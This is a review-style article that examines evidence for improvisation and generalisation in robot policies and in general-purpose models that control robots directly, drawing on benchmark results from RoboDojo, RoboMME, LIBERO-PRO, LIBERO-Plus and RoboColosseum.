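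In the banana trial, the robot made an old movement with a new tool that it did not have to choose. The dustpan trial is a much better candidate for improvisation, because lifting and tipping is a different method from sweeping, and nobody suggested it in words. The robot also matched its method to the tool, since the same fine-tuned model swept with the brush and scooped with the dustpan rather than applying one new trick to everything. Putting paper over the bowl was a useful test because it blocked the known solution.

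Generalist AI gives no success rates for any of these behaviours and describes several as happening "sometimes". A few videos are not enough to rule out luck.

It is also uncertain whether the training data lacked examples of this behavior. The company says that, to the best of its knowledge, its pretraining data contain no dustpan used this way. It ran a language search over 1,891,392 scenes and published the closest matches, which look little like the task. That is more than most developers do, but, as with π0.7, the search could have missed relevant recordings. The data come from homes, warehouses and factories, where people use dustpans to lift things and tip them into containers. If the robot learned that action from the data, applying it to a block and a bowl would still be a sensible adaptation, but a smaller step than inventing the action.

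Some of the unrequested behaviour had no clear purpose. After putting the block in the bowl, the robot sometimes laid the paper back on top. Models trained only to put one block in one bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour. The company presents the sorting as common sense, but a person who wanted one block moved might call it a mistake. These actions don't count as improvisation unless the stated goal includes tidying up.

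The company also reports, without giving measurements, that improvisation was stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because the model stayed closer to the broad range of behaviour it learned in pretraining. If the pattern holds, training that makes a robot reliable at one task may also make it less likely to find another way when that task goes wrong.

The company says in its post that GEN-1.5 produces "100 Hz action trajectories", but not whether the model encodes them as discrete tokens or continuous numbers. The model's results therefore can't show whether action tokens improve generalisation.

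### Gemini Robotics 2: demonstrations and measurements

Google DeepMind's videos of Gemini Robotics 2 show a wider range of bodies. The system, announced in July 2026, includes a VLA that controls the robot and a separate reasoning model that plans longer tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor in November. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid called Apollo 2 that is told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the right place. Other demonstrations show robots tying knots and sealing plastic bags.

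The launch video for Gemini Robotics 2 demonstrates control of a robot body that is hard to control, but it does not test the model on unfamiliar tasks. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, the developers had trained the model specifically for every task in the video, using remote control by people, example videos and simulation.

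The measured success rates are more informative. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reproduces them from the company's charts.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
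| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Inserting parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Packing various tools | 78.9% |
| | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |

The launch video shows one robot screwing in a bulb and another tying up a bag, but it does not show that such attempts failed more often than they succeeded. The GEN-1.5 clips come without success rates, so they may also make the robots look more reliable than they are. The success rates for the five-fingered hands are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 trials per task. If so, the difference between 32% and 44% is only three trials.

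Google DeepMind has also measured how quickly a smaller version of its model learns to control a new body. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for two robots that appeared only in the last stage of its training. With more hours of training data per task, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The new version learns much faster, but the low starting points show how little it could do with a new body before it had much data from it. π0.7's shirt folding was an easier kind of transfer in this respect, because its training data already included the UR5e arms doing other tasks.

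Google DeepMind has published few measurements of how its system performs on tasks it was not trained for. On the *Gemini Robotics 2* product page, the company says the system can complete a variety of tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before", but gives no success rate. It is more cautious in the documentation for the smaller version, where it lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks outside the training distribution as a known limitation.

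## General-purpose models that write robot commands directly

Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI had to search their own robot data to judge whether a behaviour was new. With direct control, researchers have much less to search, because they give the model no robot training and, in most trials, no demonstrations. If GPT-6 Astra picks up a pair of scissors, it isn't replaying a movement that the researchers recorded. But OpenAI's pretraining data are private and may include text, videos or even robot recordings of similar tasks.

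### One turn of direct control

Zhang and colleagues built their interface for a simulated robot with two arms. Fixed instructions at the start of the conversation describe the robot's axes, reach and grippers. Each turn begins with a message containing three camera images, the pose of each gripper and the number of simulation steps left. The message includes no depth measurements or object positions, so the model has to estimate distances from the images.

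Suppose the task is to pick up scissors, and the right gripper is too high and too far back. After some reasoning, the model replies with a call such as move_eef(right_y=−0.02, right_z=0.95) and a short note explaining the movement. The numbers are positions in metres, and anything the call omits stays unchanged. Software checks that the target is within bounds, plans a path for the joints and sends the arm 25 commands a second. If the arm can't reach the target, it stays still and the model receives an error message.

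The next message contains new images and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, say 20 mm. That distance measures how accurately the gripper moved, not whether the model chose the right target. If the gripper arrives exactly where the model sent it but the scissors are 3 cm further on, the mistake is visible only in the images. The model then asks for another 3 cm. The cycle repeats until the simulator detects success, the model gives up, or the trial runs out of simulation steps or reaches its limit of 100 calls. All the text stays in the conversation, but images are removed after two turns.

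### RoboDojo: good choices, poor precision

RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task 50 times and averaged a 22.48% success rate, ahead of all 40 public robot policies, the best of which, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. Direct control had improved quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, in which frontier models completed at most 5.5% of the tasks on another benchmark.

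Two other general-purpose models did far worse on RoboDojo. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88%, and DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.92% in a shorter test. Both used the same prompt and planning software as Astra, so the software can't explain Astra's success.

The average conceals large differences between tasks.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
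| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Complete an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Match an opponent's mahjong tile | 0% | 90% |

Astra did best on tasks where the robot had to work out what to do but didn't have to move precisely. On tasks with open-ended instructions, it succeeded 31% of the time, while no public policy reached 5%. On precision tasks, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the best policy. In one mahjong trial it picked out the correct tile, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts.

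For each task, the models' prompt also included a description and the scoring rules from the benchmark's wiki, which the public policies did not receive. One rule, for example, is that an object counts as picked up once it is 10 cm above its starting height. Nobody reran the policies with this text. Astra leads DM0.5 by only about three points, so the extra text could explain that lead. It can't explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, because both received the text. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) aims for a fairer comparison by limiting the model to the camera images and robot state that trained policies receive.

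RoboDojo runs some tasks with both standard and randomised layouts, and these results are more relevant to unfamiliar settings. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* that trained policies typically kept 12–16% of their success when the layouts were randomised, while Astra kept 87%. Astra did not depend on a familiar layout, since it worked out every scene from the images.

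### Why another study scored higher

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, reported 26.92% for GPT-6 Astra on the same 42 tasks. Their system, GPT-GEAR, gave the model more help. The prompt included a demonstration, with video frames, a description of the steps and the recorded movements. The model also received the cameras' positions and optical settings, and it ran at high instead of medium reasoning effort. Zhou and colleagues call the result zero-shot because nobody trained the model on the benchmark, but its prompt included a demonstration.

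They also ran 10 trials per task instead of 50. With 420 trials, chance could move the result by about four points in either direction, nearly the whole difference between the studies. The two scores therefore can't show how much the extra help mattered.

A model's score in direct control also depends on its interface. Using their own interface, Ge and colleagues found that Astra succeeded in 16% of 25 trials across five RoboDojo tasks, compared with its leaderboard average of 34.4% for those tasks. It succeeded at folding clothes 20% of the time, versus 72% on the leaderboard.

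*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) measured the effect of the interface on 20 tasks from RoboLab, a simulated benchmark consisting mainly of picking and placing. Astra initially scored 43.3%. Its score rose to 58.3% when the arm was given eight control steps per command instead of 15, then to 65% with the highest reasoning effort, 83.3% with sharper images, and 90% when the model could send several movements in one reply. Removing the wrist camera from the 65% setup lowered the score to 30%.

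Each figure comes from 60 trials. Since the researchers kept the best option at every stage, some of the improvement is probably luck. On all 120 RoboLab tasks, their system still reached 83.3%, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier system, and it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on a real robot. Two OpenAI models with a later version number, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 40% and 38.3% in the same set-up, below Astra's 58.3%.

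### Seeing the target

Many of Astra's failures seem to begin with a wrong estimate of where something is. When Zhou and colleagues had the model estimate the distance to objects in three example tasks, its average errors were 1.9, 3.8 and 3.4 cm. An error of that size may not matter when pushing a large block, but it is far too big for inserting a tube. When Wu and colleagues asked the model directly for an object's position, its estimates were off by about as much as the gripper was in failed grasps.

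Better measurements reduce failures but don't eliminate them. On four difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, Zhou and colleagues raised success from 47.5% to 60% by supplying the camera details, and to 67.5% by supplying an exact depth map.

The format of the information also affects how often the model succeeds. On five tasks that depend on touch, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone. Adding images from the touch sensors raised this to 30%, and giving the same contact forces as numbers in text raised it to 50%. When the force rose sharply during one attempt to put a bottle on a shelf, the model backed the gripper away, corrected its angle and approached again.

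Some failures had more to do with foresight, as a step that was reasonable on its own made the next one impossible. In one trial, the robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl in it. Astra opened the drawer, which then blocked the way to the bowl. On a real robot, Astra grasped a block well but turned the wrist to its joint limit, which left no room for the rotation needed to place the block.

### RoboMME: remembering what happened

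A robot that sees only the current image can't know how many times it has pressed a button or which cup hides the green cube. RoboMME tests this kind of memory with 16 simulated tasks, some of which begin with a video. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) had the model Astra choose every waypoint. They kept its earlier replies in context, along with the images they sampled from the episode. Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes, or 92.1%.

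The best policy on the leaderboard, which was trained on RoboMME demonstrations, scored 60.8%. People scored 90.5%, but they chose skills from a list and a planner with full knowledge of the scene carried them out, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Jedlicki and colleagues examined all 63 failures.

| Cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The model declared the task finished too early | 25 |
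| The gripper touched a button by accident | 12 |
| The model pressed a button too late | 11 |
| The planner found no path to the target | 5 |
| The target was beyond the arm's reach and used up the remaining time | 4 |
| The software couldn't read the model's answer | 3 |
| Other handling errors | 3 |

Forty-six of the failures came from two tasks. In one, the robot has to move a cube the way a video shows. Astra succeeded in all 21 episodes that called for lifting the cube, but in only 6 of the 29 that called for pushing it with the gripper or a stick. In every failure, it had described the right way to push, but it stopped with the gripper closed, and the benchmark requires the gripper to be open at the end. GPT-GEAR lets the model query the simulator to check whether the task is complete, and a check like that would probably have prevented many of these failures.

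In the other task, the robot must press a button the moment a moving cube reaches a target for, say, the second time. The model always named an arrival to wait for, but the researchers didn't check whether it had counted correctly, so some of these failures could be errors of memory or perception as well as timing.

RoboMME's front camera faces the robot, so the robot's left appears on the right of the image, and the instructions don't specify whose left is meant. In an earlier run, Astra used the image's left and right and failed all 50 episodes of a task that depended on them. It succeeded in all 50 after the researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining the convention. They made this and some other choices after seeing results on the test episodes, so the 92.1% result may slightly overstate how well Astra would do on new ones.

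### When a demonstration helps

If a model fails at a task and then succeeds after seeing an example, it was probably capable of the movements but hadn't found the method. If the example makes no difference, the model may have trouble carrying out the method. The RoboDojo and GPT-GEAR studies gave opposite results on this point.

Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one demonstration from a different layout of the same task. Over 340 matched trials, its success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% with images and gripper poses, and to 12.9% with a description in words. On the 15 tasks that the model had always failed, the demonstrations led to two successes in 300 trials. The researchers suggest that knowing the steps helps little when precision is the problem, or that the model copied positions that were wrong for the new layout, but their experiment can't confirm either explanation.

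Zhou and colleagues found that demonstrations led to large gains on tasks where the arm has to approach or turn an object in a particular way. They designed a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, with 36 scenes of this kind. In one, the robot must turn a long bar to fit it through a gap, and in another it must stand a book upright in a narrow slot. Astra succeeded in 4 of the 36 scenes (11.1%) without demonstrations and in half with them. In a task with two mugs, it succeeded in none of the four scenes without demonstrations and all four with them. It never managed to store a package in a drawer, with or without demonstrations.

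The form of the demonstration mattered in a separate test on five LIBERO-Plus tasks. Astra succeeded 64% of the time with no demonstration and just as often with a series of video frames, but only 46% of the time with just the first and last frames. A description of the steps raised success to 78%, and combining frames, description and recorded movements raised it to 86%. RoboDojo has many tasks that demand precision, which may help explain Zhang and colleagues' negative result. The form of their demonstrations is a less likely cause, because one version paired images with gripper poses, and Astra reached 82% in the LIBERO-Plus test with a similar pairing of video frames and recorded movements.

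GPT-GEAR also had demonstrations when it achieved its best-known score, 76% on the 50 two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. The best trained policy in the comparison scored 66.8%. On a simulated humanoid with many-jointed hands, Astra scored only 19%, while the best policy scored 60.5%.

Zhou and colleagues ran five tasks on a real robot, five times each. Astra succeeded in 40% of the trials without a demonstration and in 80% with one. It put a block in a bowl every time in both conditions. Without a demonstration, it always failed to grasp a mango longer than the gripper's maximum opening. A demonstration helped it choose a better angle and grasp the mango in three of five trials.

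### Keeping a learned policy

Trained policies are good at precise movement, and general-purpose models are good at deciding what to do, so combining them is an obvious step. The robotics company Galbot tested such hybrids in September. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) covers six domains: grippers, robot hands, mobile robots, navigation, walking, and humanoids that handle objects.

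When the hybrid is used with grippers, the policy π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps. Astra looks at the scene and either approves up to 15 of them or replaces them with a short movement of its own. On RoboDojo, 85.6% of the executed steps came from π0.5.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Direct control | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 10 tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, 10 tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
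| Mobile robot, 10 tasks from π0.5's training | 32% | 22% | 40% |
| Mobile robot, 5 combinations new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |
| Robot hands, 10 tasks (average score out of 100) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

π0.5's suggestions helped mostly where it had relevant training. Galbot used versions fine-tuned for RoboDojo and for the robot hands, and the hybrid clearly beat direct control in both cases. π0.5 had no training on the RoboLab tasks, and its suggestions brought no gain there. In unfamiliar situations, a trained policy's suggestions can also make performance worse. On combinations of skills that π0.5 had not practised, it succeeded once in 25 trials, the hybrid 9 times and direct control 14 times.

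These tests are small, and the RoboDojo figure for π0.5 comes from published results, not matched trials. The "new" combinations were also new only relative to π0.5's training data. Astra did better on them (56%) than on the familiar ones (16%), so they may have suited it better.

A hybrid also needs a reliable way to decide when to use the policy. In the mobile task of setting up a mug at a coffee machine, π0.5 succeeded three times in five by itself, while the hybrid and direct control failed every time. Wu and colleagues let Astra decide when to hand over to a trained policy, and success on their 20 tasks dropped from 90% to 58.3% because Astra handed over most of the work, even when the policy was unreliable. Success was 96.7% when the policy suggested each movement and Astra refined it.

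Galbot's results in other domains show how much direct control depends on the layer below the model. In navigation, Astra chose movements that software converted into short steps forward and turns. It followed route instructions in 46 of 50 episodes, more than any of the five navigation policies compared. For walking, it had to write 1,625 numbers for every half-second of motion, and it failed to reach the goal in all five attempts at an obstacle course. When it had to keep turning a block in a robot hand, it held the block securely throughout, but the block was at the target angle only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a specialised policy. Continuous turning requires some fingers to let go while others hold on, and Astra mostly kept the same grip.

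### Writing code for whole motions

A general-purpose model can also write a program that carries out a complete motion, so that it doesn't have to choose each waypoint. In an older approach, Code as Policies, the program also decides what happens next. Ge and colleagues separate these two jobs in their system, URAI. A programming model writes and tests tools before the trials begin. One tool approaches an object, grasps it, carries it, puts it down and withdraws. During a trial, another model picks a tool, fills in the positions, looks at the outcome and decides what to do next.

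Four models attempted five RoboDojo tasks, with 100 trials for each method. Direct control succeeded in 18% of trials, and using the tools succeeded in 53%. Much of the gain came from the block-swapping task, for which the tools included a purpose-built procedure. On the other four tasks, the success rate was 22.5% with direct control and 42.5% with the tools.

Models succeeded more often when they looked at the scene between motions. With the same tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 56% of the time when they looked at the scene after each motion before choosing the next, and 24% of the time when they wrote the whole program in advance.

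Claude Opus 5.5 also did better than Astra under direct control, with 8 successes in 25 trials against Astra's 4. These are too few trials to rank the two, but they suggest that Astra is no longer exceptional. The tools narrowed the differences between models, and even DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 8% to 48%.

Tools make a robot more capable without making it more inventive during a trial, because the method is already in the code. For example, after a first round with a general pouring tool, the programming model wrote one specifically for pouring balls into a vase. People could also guide this preparation. The programming model may have devised some of the methods itself, but it could use many practice runs to do so.

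Zhang and colleagues tested that kind of practice by having Astra write a program to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. They gave it the notes and the positions of the keys but no human fingerings. After 33 attempts, its program for "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing notes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89. Astra's program carried over only partly to other pieces. Without changes, it scored 0.90 on a C major scale it had never played, but only 0.56 on a D major scale.

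### Retries, hints and new methods

Direct control leaves an unusually good record of how a robot recovers from mistakes, because the model writes a note with each movement. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used these notes to assess each of GPT-6 Astra's actions across 12 benchmarks. An action failed if it didn't achieve the purpose stated in its note. Astra itself judged the actions, and its verdicts agreed closely with people's on a sample of 400.

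About half of the successful episodes (49.8%) contained at least one failed action, and the model recovered from 57.7% of the failures that the researchers analysed. This is an advantage over policies whose errors compound. But recovery here means only that a later action solved the problem. Typically, the model grasped an object again after missing it, which takes another attempt and a better estimate of the position, but no new method. Choosing the wrong object, category or order accounted for 0.2% of failed actions.

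Zhang and colleagues looked for more unusual corrections by altering the images, movements or coordinates in eight pick-up scenes that Astra had already solved, without explaining the changes. The table groups the clearest examples, and one from Zhou and colleagues' real robot, by where the method came from.

| What the model did | Evidence | Where the method came from |
|---|---|---|
| Kept correcting its reach when random errors averaging 10 cm disturbed every movement | 3 successes in 8 trials | Retrying the same method |
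| Switched to the arm nearer the scissors when the images were mirrored | One trial; 6 of 8 succeeded in this condition | A corrected view of the scene |
| Noticed that it had confused forwards and backwards when the coordinates were reversed | One trial; 4 of 8 succeeded in this condition | A corrected view, possibly helped by a clue |
| Used one arm's camera to guide the other arm | One success, after a failure with a smaller budget | Advice in the prompt |
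| Lifted a toy car with both hands | One trial | A hint in the prompt |
| Tipped a cup to empty it into a drawer | 2 successes in 5 trials | Neither the instruction nor a demonstration |

The most interesting correction to the model's view of the scene involved reversed coordinates. After a movement, Astra wrote that the wrist camera now showed the near edge of the table, so it must have been wrong about which way was forwards. It then changed direction and eventually picked up the scissors. The description of the movement command had contained a clue to the reversal, since it listed the permitted heights as negative numbers. Even without that clue, Astra would have been learning how its controls worked, and it still picked up the scissors in the ordinary way.

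The idea for the two-handed lift, which looks more inventive, came from the researchers, whose prompt for that trial said that two hands could share a lift. Astra worked out the details. It turned both grippers, placed one over each axle of the car and raised them together in steps of 5 mm.

Tipping the cup is the best candidate for improvisation, and the case closely resembles that of the carrot at the bottom of a tall jar. The gripper couldn't reach the objects inside the cup, and the instruction, "Transfer the cup contents into the drawer", gave a goal but no method, so tipping the cup was a suitable way to achieve it. Astra didn't tip every object, since it picked up a block in the usual way in all five trials of another task. Tipping the cup also worked twice, so it is less likely to have been an accident.

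Five trials is a small sample, and OpenAI's private training data may include robots pouring. Pouring is also one of the most familiar things people do with cups. In some of the other trials without a demonstration, the model repeatedly tried to grasp the objects it couldn't reach. After one demonstration of a similar task, it succeeded all five times and once emptied two objects in a single pour, which the demonstration hadn't shown. The robot could evidently carry out the movement already, but the model didn't reliably choose it without a demonstration.

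## Independent tests: altered tasks and blind trials

Most of the trials so far were run by people who had built the policy or the interface they were testing. Outside tests reduce the influence of their choices. Some change one detail of a simulated task that a policy already does well. Others run policies on real robots, in places and on tasks the developers did not pick.

### Doing the task or replaying the movement

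The simulated benchmark LIBERO comes with 50 human demonstrations of each task, all recorded in almost the same layout. The standard test repeats those tasks with barely visible differences in where the objects start. If the task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, a policy can succeed by locating the bottle in the camera image and reaching for it, or by repeating the demonstrated movement, as long as the bottle is in its usual place. By 2025, many policies scored above 90%, but nobody could tell from the score which method they were using.

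Two benchmarks published in October 2025 help to separate them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. A replay still works after a colour change or a reworded instruction, because the correct movement is the same. It fails if the bottle has swapped places with another object, or if the instruction now asks for the alphabet soup.

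Policies mostly did well on the first kind of change and very poorly on the second. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5, the best of the three policies tested, scored only 38%. In cruder tests, the researchers put alphabet soup where the salad dressing belonged, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air. When the instruction was "xxx", the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. It could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

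*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change, including a moved camera and a different starting pose for the arm. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with the camera moved and 6.6% with a new starting pose. Rewritten instructions lowered success rates less. With them, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%.

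OpenVLA-OFT coped with reworded instructions largely by ignoring them. On one group of tasks, it did about as well when the researchers left the instruction blank. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup anyway.

The camera results show a different weakness. Moving a camera does not change where the arm should go, so a policy that ignored its images would have been unaffected. These policies did depend on their images, since success fell almost to zero when the researchers blacked out every camera. They had learned to associate particular views with particular movements, and this association failed when the viewpoint changed. A camera on the wrist helped because its view of the gripper and the object stays much the same wherever the external camera stands.

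Training on more varied data reduced some of these failures. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The new data contained the same kinds of change as the test, so these gains are weak evidence of how the model would handle changes that nobody anticipated.

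### How 2026 policies do

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen a lot. π0 completed 53.6% of the benchmark's 10,030 altered tasks, π0.5 completed 84% to 86%, depending on the study, and the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 87.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 83.5% under direct control in the GPT-GEAR study by Zhou and colleagues (a different group from LIBERO-PRO's). However, its prompt included demonstrations, and it attempted only 400 trials.

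Altered tasks are still harder than the originals. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one policy, ABot-M0, fell from 96.75% to 80.03%. Camera changes remain a particular problem. In *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), π0.5 succeeded on one group of LIBERO tasks 98.8% of the time originally, 97.1% with a new background and 69.7% with a moved camera. Moving the camera also made the typical task take 22.5% longer.

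Progress has been slower on changes that require a different movement. The table shows LIBERO-PRO results that *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports for its own policy and an earlier one, X-VLA. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| What changes | Example | Would the old movement still work? | X-VLA | HABILIS policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Drop the salad dressing into the basket" | Yes | 83% | 93% |
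| Appearance | The bottle has a new colour | Usually | 78% | 72% |
| Position | The bottle and another object swap places | No | 2% | 18% |
| Task | The instruction asks for the alphabet soup | No | 16% | 21% |

LIBERO-PRO's headline score hides this pattern because it averages across the different kinds of change. A policy that replayed every movement perfectly would score 100% in the first two rows and zero in the last two, and so average 50%. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that OpenVLA has a headline score of 52% although it solves none of the tests with changed positions or tasks. π0.5 has a headline score of 53% but averages 11% on those two kinds of change.

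The 11% figure needs correcting because the score for changed tasks depends on which instruction the policy receives. In an independent rerun that used the instruction stored with each altered task, π0.5 scored 26% on changed tasks instead of 1%. That would raise its average for the two kinds of change to about 23%, which is still poor but suggests less rote behaviour than the leaderboard does.

Some newer policies do much better. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45% success on changed positions and tasks, and Singh and Kanjilal report 55% for RageVLA, which is far smaller than π0.5. They placed every object and fixture at random in the training data, so remembering locations did not help. They also gave the policy a list of object positions, which a separate vision module computes from the camera image. When they shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images unchanged,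 success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The arm was therefore moving to the listed positions rather than following a remembered path.

In these 2026 tests, developers evaluated their own policies on tasks that others had designed. The results also show that progress on one kind of change need not carry over to another. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a policy that completed 69.2% of LIBERO-Plus but only 9.5% of the LIBERO-PRO tests with swapped positions. In *StellaVLA* (2026), a policy with a demonstration in its input beat a comparable policy by 23.5 percentage points when the camera moved, but by only 0.1 points when the layout changed, because the demonstrated positions no longer matched the scene. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the same problem explained why demonstrations made GPT-6 Astra perform worse.

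A successor benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), splits the changes more finely. On one group of tasks, X-VLA scored above 90% on ten of the 22 fixed changes and 0% on six.

Passing all these tests would still not amount to improvisation, because the demonstrated method (grasp, lift, put down) still works.

### New colours and new counts

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, tested similar changes on a real robot. Their set-up of a low-cost arm, two cameras and a photographer's light box costs about $1,050. They fine-tuned four VLAs on 500 demonstrations of ten tasks and trained three smaller policies from scratch on the same data. Each policy had five attempts at each familiar task and at altered versions of eight of them.

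Five of those eight involved picking up, stacking or folding things with new colours or shapes. On these, three of the VLAs (SmolVLA, π0 and π0.5) succeeded in 36 of 75 familiar trials and 34 of 75 altered ones. Their combined total barely changed, but π0.5 fell from 17 successes in 25 to 12. The policies trained from scratch fell from 11 successes in 75 to 6, which fits the view that pretraining helps with unfamiliar appearances. The fourth VLA, X-VLA, also fell, from 6 in 25 to 3.

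The other three tasks required counting. In training, for example, the robot lifted a bowl once or three times, and in the test it had to lift the bowl two, four or five times. Even with familiar counts, the same three VLAs succeeded in only 10 of 45 trials, and with new counts they succeeded in 4 of 45. When the task was to shake pepper a set number of times, policies often kept shaking and never put the pepper down.

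The likely cause is a lack of memory, the ability that RoboMME tests. VLA-REPLICA therefore separates two seemingly small changes to a task, a yellow plate and a need to remember what the robot has just done. Pretraining on images prepares a policy for the plate, but it cannot provide a record of the robot's recent actions.

Five trials per task are too few to rank the policies closely, but the test appears to be repeatable. Someone with no experience of the benchmark built a second copy elsewhere. On the tasks that Huang and colleagues repeated there, average success was 48% for familiar tasks, compared with 49% on the original setup, and 50% for altered tasks, compared with 55%.

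### From fixed tests to blind pairs

A fixed set of tasks makes comparisons fair, but it covers little of what a robot might meet, and developers can eventually tune their policies to it. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let testers at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. Each tester wrote an instruction and ran two policies in turn from the same starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. The testers made 612 such comparisons among seven policies, all on the same type of Franka arm. The resulting ranking was closer than that of a conventional single-site evaluation to a ranking based on trying every policy on every task.

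*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose first results appeared in November 2026, is much larger. It reports 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites over 41 days, in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories. Paid operators ran the trials. The researchers tested five VLAs (GR00T N1.7, π0.5, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2) and three general-purpose models under direct control (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7).

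In the main part of the study, the Open Track, no model was given demonstrations of the task, though the VLAs had been trained on data from the same kind of robot. An operator might put a mug and a coaster on a library desk and write "place the mug on the coaster". The system assigns two models, known to the operator only as A and B. Model A tries the task, the operator restores the scene, and model B tries it with the same robot, objects and time limit. The operator then records which did better and how far each got, and rates the task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

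The blinding is probably imperfect when a VLA is compared with a general-purpose model. The general-purpose model has to wait for its provider's servers before every movement, so an experienced operator could often guess which kind was moving the arm. Knowing this could influence the operator's preference, but it matters less when judging whether the mug ended up on the coaster.

### A rating that allows for difficulty

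Because operators choose the tasks, one model may get easier ones than another, and its raw success rate would then flatter it. Nguyen and colleagues estimate each model's ability θ together with each task's difficulty β, using a formula from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. Published ratings use a scale like the one for chess players and equal about 1,500 + 174θ, where θ is the model's ability.

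A model rated 1,600 has an ability of 100/174, or about 0.58. On a hard task with a difficulty of 2, its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.42), or about 19%, compared with 12% for a model rated 1,500. On an easy task with a difficulty of −1, their chances are 83% and 73%. Success on the hard task therefore raises a model's estimated ability more than success on the easy one.

The difficulty estimates come partly from the operators' ratings and partly from the results. An estimate falls if both models succeed and rises if both fail. RoboArena's ranking also accounted for difficulty, but it was based on the testers' preferences between the two policies.

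The ratings are more reliable for some robots than for others. The researchers split the sites into two random halves and ranked the models separately in each. The two rankings put about 85% of model pairs in the same order for the Franka arm and for the Bimanual-YAM, a two-armed robot. For the SO-101, a low-cost arm, the figure was 59%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### General-purpose models against VLAs

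GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the SO-101 and the Bimanual-YAM. In the 901 pairs that matched a general-purpose model with a VLA, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and 242 were ties. On average, the general-purpose models got 5.3 percentage points further through the task than the VLAs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by an average of 12.1 and 11.0 points, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5.

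These models had no robot training, so even a narrow lead is striking. They also worked under tighter conditions than in some earlier studies, with at most 30 calls per trial, compared with 100 in the RoboDojo study by Zhang and colleagues. They had to specify an angle for every joint instead of a position for the gripper. A better interface might raise these results, since Wu and colleagues more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's score in simulation by improving its interface.

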